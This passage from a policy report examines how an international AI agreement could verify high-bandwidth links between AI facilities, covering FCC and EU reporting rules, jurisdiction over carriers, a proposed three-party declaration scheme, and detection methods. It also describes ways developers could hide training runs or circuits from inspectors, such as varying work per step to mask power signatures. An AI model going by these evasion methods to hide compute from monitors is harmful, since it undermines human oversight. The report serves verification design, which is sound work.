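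Such an order conceals an investigation, so it would not normally keep a circuit off a treaty register, but a classified contract could. If an intelligence agency leased fiber between two AI facilities under a classified contract, the carrier's employees could go to prison for reporting the lease without permission. China would have as much reason to doubt that part of the American declaration as the United States would to doubt China's.

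Merrill could at least challenge the order in court, and American carriers have many shareholders, competitors and former employees who can speak to the press. Long concealment is therefore riskier in the United States than in China, but the surveillance program still stayed secret for about four years, much longer than a training run takes.

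## Foreign operators and circuit reporting in the United States and the European Union

The United States already makes some companies report the capacity of their cables, and the European Union asks data centers about the bandwidth of their connections. Neither rule would reveal a link between two AI facilities in the same country, but they show which facts a government can get from operators, including foreign ones.

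### What the FCC collects

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, collects circuit capacity reports each year under rule 47 CFR 43.82. According to the FCC's *Filing Manual for Section 43.82 Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026), companies licensed to land a submarine cable in the United States must file. Common carriers, which offer transmission to the public, must also file if they hold capacity on a submarine cable to another country. The reports are due by March 31 and give capacity as of the previous December 31.

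For each cable, a company enters the capacity it owns, its net long-term rights of use and its net leases from other carriers, all in Gbit/s. A company that owns 2,000 Gbit/s, has sold another company a long-term right to 500, and leases 100 from a third would enter 2,000, −500 and 100, for a total of 1,600. Subtracting the sold capacity avoids counting it twice.

The company then divides the total into activated and non-activated capacity. Activated capacity includes capacity used by customers or the company's own staff, capacity reserved for repairs, and spare capacity ready for immediate use. It therefore corresponds to installed capacity, not to traffic. At the end of 2022, companies had activated only 16.7% of the 4.7 million Gbit/s they held, according to the FCC's *2022 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables*.

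A vague definition can make such figures misleading. In December 2018 the FCC clarified that a cable's "available capacity" includes unlit capacity. The reported capacity of the Taino-Carib cable, which links the United States to the British Virgin Islands, rose from 120 Gbit/s for 2017 to 40,400 Gbit/s for 2018, probably mainly because of this clarification. An inspector who saw a similar jump in a treaty register might suspect a large new link.

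An officer of the company must certify that the report is accurate and complete, and the company must keep its supporting records for three years. The work is modest, at 21 hours for each of the 133 companies expected to file, according to the FCC's estimates in *Annual Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026).

Companies can keep their figures from the public by ticking a box, and most do. They need not justify the request until someone asks to see the data. In the 2022 figures, operators withheld the capacity of 57 of the 64 cables, so the public could see little more than regional totals.

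### What the FCC dropped and added

The FCC's reports used to include terrestrial and satellite circuits to other countries, which the agency counted to set annual fees. *Part 43 Reporting Requirements for U.S. Providers of International Services* (2017) describes how the agency considered streamlining the capacity reports, and the rule now covers only submarine cables. As a result, the Crosslake Fibre cable is on the FCC's list because it crosses the Canadian border under Lake Ontario, but a cable that crosses the same border on land would not be.

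The FCC also gave up a useful check. Until the reports for 2024, the operator of each cable reported the cable's total capacity, while the companies with a share in it reported what they owned. The FCC could then compare the two:

| Region | Owners' total as a share of operators' total, 2019 | The same share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Atlantic | 103.9% | 100.0% |
| Pacific | 104.3% | 95.6% |
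| All | 98.0% | 96.9% |

These figures agree far better than the chemical trade reports do, but they make the system look more accurate than it is. In the FCC's *2019 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables*, owners in the Americas reported about 86,600 Gbit/s too little, while owners in the other two regions reported about 25,100 Gbit/s more than their cables could carry, so the errors partly cancel in the overall figure. Of the 43 operators in 2022, 41 also filed as owners, so the comparison was often between two reports from the same company. Even the 3.1% gap in 2022 was large in absolute terms, at about 161,600 Gbit/s, or 404 wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s.

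The FCC abolished the operators' report in 2025 to spare companies a duplicate filing. A treaty body would want to keep both filings so that it could check one against the other.

At the same time, the FCC adopted new requirements, which the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Reminds Cable Landing Licensees and Common Carriers* (2026) lists. They took effect on July 8, 2026, according to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Submarine Cable License Rules* (2026), so the first reports to include them should be due in March 2027. Companies must now:

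- report their capacity on submarine cables between two points in the United States
- identify the cable and landing points for each fiber pair they buy, sell or lease, and name whoever manages the pair if the owner does not
- state whether they own or control the terminals at the American end, the foreign end or both

The last two requirements come closer to a circuit declaration than anything in the nuclear, chemical or ITU rules. They distinguish the owner of the strands from the company that manages them, and they identify who controls the terminals. The FCC considers these terminals among the cable equipment most important to national security.

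The FCC may also now share confidential figures, without first notifying the company, with the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and Team Telecom, a group of agencies that reviews foreign ownership. An international treaty body is not on that list, so Congress or the FCC would have to add it.

### The gap on land

The FCC's capacity reports cover submarine cables only up to the point where they come ashore. The new rule on domestic cables covers routes such as the one from California to Hawaii, but not fiber on land. The reports therefore don't include Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta or any other overland link between American data centers.

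Licensing does not fill the gap. Since 1999 the FCC has given every domestic carrier blanket permission to build and operate lines inside the country, so carriers do not apply for each line. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) explains that the underlying law, section 214 of the Communications Act, generally applies only to common carriers. A cloud company that runs a private network on its own fiber is not a common carrier.

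Cloud companies do, however, report on their undersea cables. GU Holdings, Google's cable subsidiary, filed operator reports for four cables in 2019 and nine in 2022, and subsidiaries of Microsoft and Meta filed too. They had to report because landing a cable requires a license, whether or not the owner sells capacity. These companies therefore already report some private fiber. A law that covered fiber between AI facilities would mostly need an equivalent trigger for reporting on land, such as connecting a fiber pair to a declared site.

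### The European data center return

The European Union collects data by site instead of by cable. Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, mainly an energy measure, applies to data centers whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, that is about 500 H100s, so the rule covers far smaller sites than a cap of 10,000 chips would. Operators had to file their first reports, covering 2023, by September 15, 2024. Since 2025, the yearly deadline has been May 15.

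The regulation requires a report of the site's energy and water use, its incoming and outgoing traffic bandwidth, and the amount of data that entered and left during the year. It does not require a list of circuits, their suppliers or their far ends. Like a national total, the bandwidth figure does not show which buildings are connected.

The total could still help check a company's declarations. If a company declared circuits worth 2,000 Gbit/s to a treaty body but reported 25,000 Gbit/s for the same site under the energy rules, the difference would need explaining. But the European Commission and member states must keep individual reports confidential and publish only aggregate figures, so the treaty body would need new legal permission to see the reports. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt from the energy reporting rules.

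Early counts suggested that only about a third of the covered data centers had filed returns for 2023, the first reporting year. With so few filing, a missing return is almost no evidence that an operator is trying to hide a site. The bandwidth figures are probably least reliable for shared buildings, where customers order their own links and the landlord does not run their routers.

| | FCC capacity report | EU data center return |
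|---|---|---|
| Who files | Submarine cable licensees, and common carriers with capacity on the cables | Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment |
| What the capacity figure covers | One company's share of one cable | All the connections of one site |
| What it shows about the far end | The cable's landing points, but not the buildings beyond them | Nothing |
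| Fiber on land within one country | Not covered | Part of the site's total, but not listed separately |
| Who may see individual figures | The FCC and some other agencies, and the public if the company does not object | The Commission and the member state |

A good starting point for a circuit declaration would be a form that records the site, as the European return does, and the owner, manager and terminals, as the American one does. The form would also need to record the building at the far end of the circuit, which neither return covers.

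### Which government can demand a report

Many of the companies that would have to complete such a form are foreign. A government can base its demand on the territory where the equipment stands, on a license it has granted, or on the company's nationality. If none of these applies, it can sometimes order a company within its jurisdiction to include certain requirements in its contract with the supplier.

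In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory without permission. A government can therefore order a carrier of its own nationality to hand over records about a foreign data center, but cannot send officials there to collect them without that state's permission.

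| Situation | Who can compel the report | Ground | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign carrier holds a license in the host state | The host state | Territory and license | Records about the far end may be abroad |
| A carrier from a party to the agreement works abroad | The host state, and the carrier's home state | Territory for the host, nationality for the home state | Local law may forbid the carrier to send records home |
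| A circuit has its ends in two party states | Each state, for its own end | Territory, or a license | One company may supply both reports |
| The fiber owner is based outside the agreement | The state where the fiber lies, if it is a party. Otherwise, a party can only put conditions on the owner's customer | Territory, or contract | An owner with no business in a party state can refuse |

Host states have the most leverage over foreign carriers that hold a local license, and the FCC has used it to collect capacity reports. The foreign carriers that filed for 2022 include KT Corporation of South Korea, SoftBank of Japan, Angola Cables and VNPT, which the Vietnamese government owns. They had to report capacity as a condition of doing business in the United States, but only for the American end.

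A carrier's home state has a weaker claim when the carrier works abroad. It can instruct the parent company, much as the American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control even if they store it in another country. A local subsidiary is harder to reach because a company usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, as the International Court of Justice held in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to extend their criminal law to their nationals abroad, but only to natural persons, not companies. An AI agreement should therefore cover companies that a party's nationals control as well as those incorporated in its territory.

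The home state's report is a useful second source if the host state has joined the agreement, and it may be the only source if the host has not.

For a circuit between two party states, such as one from Ohio to Frankfurt, each government can demand a report from whoever runs the terminals on its territory. Both landing points of a submarine cable are within a state's territory, even though the middle may not be. But if Microsoft runs the terminals at both ends, the American and German reports will come from the same database. The FCC's new question about terminals at the foreign end would let officials recognize such cases, and they could then ask the fiber owner or the landlords for a separate account.

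A fiber owner from a state outside the agreement must still obey local law wherever its cable runs through a party state. The difficulty is finding someone to hold responsible. The EU's data protection law addresses this by requiring many foreign companies without an EU office to appoint a representative there. A circuit-reporting law could do the same and bar operators of AI facilities from using fiber whose owner has no representative.

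If the cable lies wholly outside the agreement's territory, the party state can get this information only through contracts. It can forbid its AI facilities to buy a link unless every supplier on the route agrees to disclose the far end and the installed capacity. American rules already work through customers and suppliers in this way. The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2026) bars a cable licensee from signing a lease that would let a company under a foreign adversary's control install, own or manage terminals on a cable landing in the United States. The FCC can enforce this by punishing the licensee, so it does not need power over the foreign company.

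Contract is the weakest of the four grounds, though, because an AI developer that was hiding a link would ignore a disclosure clause rather than enforce it. If both ends of the circuit are also outside the agreement, no party has any of the four grounds.

### American measures against Chinese carriers

The United States has used its licensing power to remove Chinese carriers from its market. In 2019 the FCC refused a license to China Mobile's American subsidiary. It revoked the authorization of China Telecom's subsidiary in 2021. In 2022 it did the same to China Unicom's subsidiary and to Pacific Networks and ComNet, two smaller companies under Chinese state control. Federal appeals courts upheld all the revocations. The FCC had found, among other things, that China Telecom's network misrouted large amounts of traffic, often for months at a time and sometimes including US government traffic.

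The revocations ended the companies' right to sell service as common carriers but did not require them to remove their equipment. The companies' affiliates also kept their blanket domestic permission. *Stranger Pings*, an August 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, found that all three large carriers still have extensive unregulated operations in the United States, including routers in commercial data centers.

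When an operator lost its authorization, its reporting duty shrank too. China Telecom (Americas) and China Unicom Americas appear on the list of companies that filed capacity reports for 2019, but not on the list for 2022. Their parent groups still filed for 2022, as did China Mobile International and a newly listed affiliate, China Telecom Global, so the FCC still received reports on Chinese capacity on submarine cables. But a company that has lost its authorization, holds no cable license and sells only private services no longer has to file, even if its equipment stays in place. A duty based on territory would continue for as long as the equipment remained there.

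An FCC order from early 2026 requires holders of many kinds of FCC licenses to attest whether they are under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, a category that includes China. A 10% stake can count as control. Licensees that answer yes must disclose more, and the answers will be public. Since July 8, submarine cable licensees that answer yes must also file a separate annual report.

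These attestations would help a treaty body establish whether two reports on a circuit are independent, a use the FCC did not have in mind. The reports are independent only if different people control the companies that made them.

On April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed to go further. It would exclude companies on its Covered List, which names suppliers that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, from the blanket permission to provide domestic service. They could still apply individually. The FCC also asked for comments on two broader measures:

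- a ban on American carriers interconnecting with the excluded companies
- a ban on interconnecting with any facility that a listed company owns or operates, including data centers and points of presence (the places where networks meet)

The FCC tentatively concluded that interconnecting with a company excluded on security grounds would be an unreasonable practice under the Communications Act, which would let it impose a ban without new legislation. It also raised the possibility of exempting particular points of presence.

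China Unicom's American subsidiary and an American telecom trade group objected in June. The subsidiary argued that Chinese carriers are the main gateways for traffic between China and the United States and that a blanket ban would break an important part of the global network (Qi, 2026, *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections*).

As far as public records show, the interconnection ban was still a proposal in early December 2026. But the FCC voted on November 19 to stop the three large carriers from directly obtaining American phone numbers for internet calls (Zhang, 2026, *China urges US to revoke proposed telecom restrictions*). That measure would not affect a fiber circuit between data centers. China's commerce ministry called on the United States to revoke the restrictions.

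### The loss of an outside reporter

A foreign carrier can know about circuits that the host government would prefer to conceal. If China Telecom's subsidiary supplied a link between data centers in Virginia and Ohio, and the United States left it out of its declaration on security grounds, the Chinese government could learn of the omission from the parent company. Subsidiary employees told the House committee's investigators that service orders and fault reports for many circuits pass through offices in Shanghai and Hong Kong.

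Removing the subsidiary eliminates that source. The United States has no equivalent in China, because foreign companies cannot control a basic telecom carrier there. If both countries exclude each other's carriers, the declaration of each country's domestic circuits will depend almost entirely on companies that its own government can silence.

The loss is probably limited. An American developer planning a secret training run would be unlikely to rent fiber from China Telecom, and Chinese carriers in the United States mostly handle traffic to and from China. Their local staff may also lack the information a declaration would require. A compliance officer at China Unicom's subsidiary told the investigators that he did not ask for the names of the parent company's customers in China, so the subsidiary could not have identified them in a declaration.

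An interconnection ban would have a larger effect on circuits between the two countries. Today a direct circuit can have an American carrier at one end and a Chinese carrier at the other, and each government has good reason to check the report from the other end. After a ban, the traffic might pass through a carrier in Singapore instead. If Singapore had joined the agreement, its carrier's reports could be more neutral than those of either the American or the Chinese carrier. If it had not, the treaty body would see one circuit from the United States to Singapore and another from China to Singapore, with no evidence linking them.

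The security case for excluding Chinese carriers remains strong, because the access that would let them expose a hidden American circuit would also let them spy on the traffic. Carriers from less hostile states could expose hidden circuits at lower risk. NTT of Japan and Orange of France both have American subsidiaries that filed capacity reports for 2022. An agreement could encourage states to keep such companies in their markets, and could require expelled carriers to deposit their circuit records with the treaty body before they leave.

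## How a circuit declaration would work and be checked

No existing regime would show a treaty body which AI facilities share a fast link, but several have parts that a circuit declaration could use. The table compares five of them with the MIRI draft treaty.

| Regime | Who has the duty | Who files | What triggers a report | How often | What officials can check it against | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
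| MIRI draft treaty | Member states | The state | A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Every 90 days | Chip sales records, inspections | Smaller groups of chips |
| Nuclear Additional Protocol | States with a protocol in force | The state, or Euratom for some material | A nuclear site, listed activity or listed export | Yearly, or quarterly for exports | Inspections, satellite images, the importing state's answer on request | Measures that a nuclear-weapon state does not accept, such as those the American security exclusion removes |
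| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 member states | The state | Work with a listed chemical, or plant output, above a set amount | Yearly, with advance notice of Schedule 1 transfers | The trading partner's report, inspections | Small amounts, weak mixtures, plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives |
| ITU frequency register | 194 member states | The state | Possible interference abroad, international service, or a wish for recognition | Once for each new assignment | The rules, earlier entries, other governments' objections | Amateur stations, ship-to-ship radio, much military radio |
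| FCC capacity report | Submarine cable licensees, and common carriers with capacity on the cables | The company | Capacity on a submarine cable | Yearly | Company records and, until 2025, the cable operator's report | Fiber on land |
| EU data center return | Data center operators | The company | At least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Yearly | No second company's report | Sites that serve only defense or civil protection |

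The regimes differ most in whether a second party reports the same fact. The OPCW routinely compares the figures of both trading partners. The IAEA asks importing states only about shipments the agency selects, and the FCC dropped its second report in 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds a similar weakness in American, European and British policy on AI computing, which relies on figures companies report about themselves.

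Exemptions also tend to favor powerful states. The protocols of all five recognized nuclear-weapon states and India differ significantly from the IAEA's model, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. Negotiators of an AI agreement would probably argue hardest over what to exempt.

### Three reports on each link

The scheme below is original to this report. The AI facility, the fiber owner and the terminal operator (whoever runs the transmission equipment) would each report a link to the government that has authority over them. Each would supply what its own records contain.

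| Field | AI facility | Fiber owner | Terminal operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| End points | The building and room at each end | Where its own strands begin and end | The location of each terminal |
| Strands | Number in use at the site | Number sold or leased, or the share of a strand's spectrum | Number in use |
| Installed capacity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum capacity | No | No | Yes |
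| Customer | Who uses the link | Who bought or leased the strands | Who bought the transmission |
| Dates | Connection, last change, disconnection | Start and end of the contract | Activation, last upgrade, removal |
| Control | Parent company and any controlling government | The same | The same |

Installed capacity is what the fitted equipment could carry in one direction today, even if some or all of it is idle. Maximum capacity is what the same terminals could carry with every slot filled. A fiber pair with 10 wavelengths at 400 Gbit/s and room for 64 has an installed capacity of 4,000 Gbit/s and a maximum capacity of 25,600 Gbit/s. The difference shows how far a customer could expand without replacing the terminals or leasing more fiber.

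The FCC has begun to regulate terminal operators as a separate group. In an order on submarine cables, the FCC (2025) noted that customers with long-term rights to dark fiber may resell part of it to others, who can install their own terminals. In June, the FCC (2026) adopted a licensing requirement for this equipment. *Leveraging Digital Twin Technologies* (2026) describes how several operators can share the light spectrum of a single fiber. A fiber owner's strand count may therefore understate the number of users, which is why the declaration also covers shares of spectrum.

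A fiber owner would name its customer and leave the capacity fields blank, and the government would seek the missing information from the customer. The fiber owner would not have to vouch for the terminal operator. INCOMPAS (2026), an American telecom trade group, objected in August to making cable licensees police the companies that own and operate terminals.

Before ordering a link, the AI facility would get a reference number from its government and give it to its suppliers to include in their own reports. The IAEA already identifies each entry by state, declaration number and entry number, and an importing state cites that reference when it confirms a shipment. Suppliers would have to refuse to connect an AI facility that has no number. The facility should give suppliers the number and the end points but not the capacity it plans to report, because they could copy that figure into their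 own reports.

A company that filled more than one of the three roles would file a single report covering each of them. The government would seek a second account from a landlord or the owner of the amplifier huts.

All figures would be as of the end of the last day of the quarter. Companies would report within 15 days and the government would file within 30. The first declaration would be due 120 days after the treaty took effect, along with the MIRI draft's chip register. States could send corrections at any time, as they can to the IAEA.

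Companies would also give 14 days' notice before connecting a link or raising its installed capacity, the same period the draft sets for moving chips. Without advance notice, a link connected on January 1 might not appear in a declaration until April 30, when a four-month training run could already be over. For emergency repairs, companies could instead file a report within three days.

### Choosing the trigger

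A treaty could require declarations for every circuit above a set capacity, or for every circuit that ends at a declared AI facility. A capacity threshold can cover a link between two undeclared sites, but it also covers many circuits unrelated to AI. A single Zayo cable with 64 wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s on each fiber pair could hold about 55,000 circuits, each above every threshold proposed so far.

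A facility trigger would produce a much shorter list. Even if all of the roughly 500 data centers above 10 megawatts were AI facilities with 50 outside links each, states would have only 25,000 links to declare. A facility trigger would also cover dark fiber with no stated capacity and the slower links that low-communication training can use. It would not need revision as equipment gets faster.

The weakness of a circuit declaration is that it depends on the list of AI facilities. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centers too. If that assumption is right, an agreement would have to count many more buildings as AI facilities, and the list of links would grow too.

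The facility trigger is the better main rule. A narrower capacity rule could supplement it by requiring terminal operators to report any link of 1,000 Gbit/s or more between two buildings of the same customer, even if neither building was a declared AI facility. Fiber owners often do not know a link's capacity, so they would instead keep a list of their dark fiber customers and show it to their government on request.

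Neither trigger works well for the public internet. An ordinary internet connection has no fixed far end, so the register would show only that two AI facilities each bought service from a provider. If the facilities used those connections for low-communication training, no entry would link one facility to the other.

### Five invented circuits

Suppose Northfield, an invented AI facility in state A, has five links. The table gives the first reports in Gbit/s and the installed capacity that the treaty body would record after checking.

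| Link from Northfield | Northfield | Fiber owner | Terminal operator | Far end | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching link to an AI facility in state B | 400 | Share of one pair | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Link with differing capacities, to an AI facility in state A | 1,600 | One pair | 3,200 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Link with no report from the far end, in state B | 800 | Share of one pair | 800 | None | 800 |
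| Dark fiber to an AI facility in state A | Blank | One pair | None | Blank | 4,000 |
| Link with a backup path, to an AI facility in state B | 800 | One pair on each of two routes | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |

Inspectors would have no reason to question the matching link, but they should still visit some matching links at random. Northfield and its carrier might both have copied 400 Gbit/s from the contract without checking the equipment. During a visit, an honest operator could show the inspectors a single 400 Gbit/s wavelength and a port log going back to the activation date.

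For the link with differing capacities, the treaty body would ask both companies for a list of the wavelengths fitted on the last day of the quarter, without telling either what the other had reported. Suppose the carrier has fitted eight wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s and Northfield reported only the four it uses. The definition of installed capacity includes idle equipment, so Northfield and the facility at the far end would correct their figures to 3,200 Gbit/s. An inspector could confirm that the other four wavelengths are idle by checking that they are not connected to router ports. If they are connected, the treaty body would need a further explanation from Northfield.

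For the link with no report from the far end, the treaty body would ask state B what connects the building there to Northfield, again without revealing the 800 Gbit/s. State B might truthfully answer that the building houses no AI chips, so it owed no facility report, and that a second carrier takes the traffic on to a company's offices 40 kilometers away. The second carrier should have reported its terminals and would now do so. State B's answer would be useful because someone could check the company and building named in it. If state B denied that the link existed, the treaty body would ask for the landlord's cross-connect records and request a visit.

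For the dark fiber, the treaty body would ask who runs the terminals. Northfield might reply that it does, that its staff thought the carrier was responsible for filling in the capacity field, and that the terminals have 10 wavelengths at 400 Gbit/s, with room for 64 in total. It would then file the missing terminal operator's report. Until it did, the treaty body could assume the full capacity of 25,600 Gbit/s, which would give Northfield a reason to answer quickly.

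Northfield might instead reply that the pair is a spare with nothing attached. Inspectors could then look at the panel and seal the connectors. The IAEA relies heavily on seals, with more than 23,000 installed at nuclear facilities, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. A broken seal would mean that someone might have used the pair since the last visit.

The backup path adds capacity only if both routes can carry different traffic at the same time, which a wiring diagram would show. If one 800 Gbit/s connection feeds a switch that chooses between the routes, the capacity is 800 Gbit/s, and both routes belong under one reference number. If each route has its own router ports, the capacity is 1,600 Gbit/s, even if Northfield calls one of them a backup. The FCC would not make this distinction, because its filing manual counts capacity reserved for restoration as activated.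 That method is sensible for measuring how much capacity a company holds, but it overstates how fast two sites can exchange data.

Northfield first reported a total of 3,600 Gbit/s, and the checks raised it to 9,200, although nobody had lied. Most of the increase came from the dark fiber, for which neither Northfield nor the fiber owner had given a capacity. A treaty body that followed up only on conflicting numbers would have missed the dark fiber, which was the largest link on the list.

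### When agreement between reports is evidence

Suppose Northfield wants to hide a link and leaves it out of its own report. Exposure then depends on the suppliers, and it becomes more likely as more of them report independently. To illustrate with an invented figure, if the fiber owner and the terminal operator each have an independent 30% chance of exposing the link, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If the link crosses a border and two more independent suppliers with the same chance handle the far side, the total rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

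Reports on a link are independent if its ends lie in states that do not coordinate their answers, or if the companies filing them have separate owners and no government directs what they report. A company that runs the terminals at both ends of a cross-border link counts as one reporter. The control field in each report would help the treaty body spot such cases.

If one government directs all three reporters, even a perfect match between their reports proves little. The treaty body then needs evidence from a source other than that government, or access to the equipment.

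*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of such evidence: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical methods need further development, but whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and a hidden circuit may need only a few engineers.

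Power meters look more promising. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that identifies training by the repeating rhythm of its steps in a facility's power use. In simulations where the operator claimed to be running inference and made no effort to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

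They also tested eight ways to hide training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of runs. In small-scale tests, hiding training this way required 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well.

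These results matter for circuits because they do not depend on how much data leaves the building. Under low-communication training, each site still repeats its own training steps, so a power meter should be able to detect them even if the link is too slow to attract attention. If two sites showed the same irregular rhythm at the same times, inspectors would have good reason to check for a connection between them. The main uncertainty is that Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power data, and a real facility runs many jobs at once.

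Inspectors could also check the cables leaving a declared site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that another party can verify it later. If all permitted traffic had to pass through the gateway, an undeclared circuit would need a cable that bypassed it, and inspectors could look for that cable in the rooms where cables enter the building.

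Both methods require inspectors to know where the site is. An undeclared site has no meter or gateway and files no facility report, so only the fiber owner and the terminal operator could reveal it. How much they would reveal depends on what the developer buys:

- If it buys lit service of 1,000 Gbit/s or more between two of its warehouses, the carrier's report would name both buildings.
- If it leases dark fiber and stays silent about its terminals, only the fiber owner's customer list would show the link.
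- If it also owns the fiber, no other company has to report anything.

A good lead is of little use if inspectors can't get access to the site. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions require consensus. Its initial members are the United States and China, so as the draft is worded, either could block an inspection on its own territory. An agreement that covered circuits would do better to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

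### The register as a target map

The most serious objection to a circuit register is that it would show saboteurs which cables to cut and spies which ones to tap. Even if the treaty body kept the list from rival governments, hackers might steal it. Harack and colleagues consider this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

Companies and regulators already treat such information as sensitive. Telecom operators generally do not publish their network layouts, and the FCC withholds maps showing exactly where submarine cables lie. But some of the layout is easy to infer. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Urban Monitoring* (2026) mapped fiber access across the Tel Aviv area by entering addresses on operators' websites, and found fiber on most streets. An attacker with a register could also learn which strands connect two AI facilities,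 which knowing that a street has fiber would not reveal.

Operators could declare the ends of each link but not the route between them, which would make the register much less useful to someone looking for a remote place to cut a cable. A treaty body needs to know the ends so it can inspect the terminals, but it can usually do without the route. The drawback is that a developer could connect a third site partway along the route, and inspectors couldn't tell from the declaration where to look for it.

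Declaring only approximate locations for a circuit's end points would weaken verification more. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, use a map grid for nuclear sites in North Korea, with squares about 1.15 miles by 0.89 miles. In a district full of data centers, one square could contain a dozen buildings, and the treaty body could not tell which one a circuit entered. Using a grid would also do little to keep the locations of AI facilities secret, because the chip register already contains them.

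States could instead keep the detailed records at home and let inspectors read them there. A hacker who broke into the treaty body's systems would find no list. The MIRI draft has a similar rule for training runs, under which inspectors can review data and code on site but cannot take copies away. However, officials could rewrite the records between visits, and the treaty body could not compare two states' records in one place.

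Cryptography can prevent the rewriting. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed their method for North Korea, which might refuse to hand over a list of nuclear sites that could guide an attack. It would work for circuits as follows:

1. The state writes an entry for each circuit and adds a secret random number, so that nobody can guess the entry and test the guess.
2. A hash function turns each entry into a short code. Finding a different entry with the same code is not feasible.
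3. The state combines the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one code remains. It gives only this final code to the treaty body.
4. When inspectors later ask about a circuit, the state reveals that entry and the few codes needed to recalculate the final one. With 65,536 entries, it would need 16 of them.

If the result matches the code that the treaty body received at the start, the entry has not changed, and the inspectors have learned nothing about the other circuits. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests a related system for missile silos, which uses public random numbers to select the silos a state must show. A treaty body could choose circuits the same way, so that neither the state nor the inspectors controlled the selection.

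Random checks work well against widespread false reporting but poorly against a single lie. If 100 of 10,000 sealed entries were false and inspectors opened 200, they would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only one entry were false, the chance would be 2%. Inspectors would never draw a circuit that the state had left out. Philippe and colleagues deal with omissions by letting the other side name a suspicious location. The state must then prove that its sealed declaration includes the location or accept a special inspection. The other side needs outside evidence to make such a challenge, and naming the location may reveal what an intelligence agency knows.

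*Topology-Hiding Connectivity-Assurance for QKD Inter-Networking* (Cozzolino, Krenn and Lorünser, 2026) describes a newer technique, designed for networks that distribute encryption keys. Several operators can jointly prove that a secure connection exists between two end points without revealing the layout of their networks. This might help confirm that a declared link is real, or that a backup path is separate from the main one. But a treaty body mostly needs assurance that no undeclared links exist, which this kind of proof does not give.

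The most protective option is inspection on request, with no register. The state would answer questions about particular buildings and show the terminals to visiting inspectors. An attacker would have no register to steal, but the treaty body would have to suspect a link before it could ask about one, which gives up most of the benefit of having carriers report.

How much of each report to disclose should depend on whether the link crosses a border. For a link between two states, comparing the two states' reports provides the best evidence available from the register, so the treaty body's staff should receive both end points in full, without the route. For a domestic link, one government may control all the reports, so sealing them and opening a random sample sacrifices less evidence. The facility, the fiber owner and the terminal operator should each seal their own report on the day they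 file it, so that officials cannot later edit one to match another, though a government could still dictate all three beforehand.
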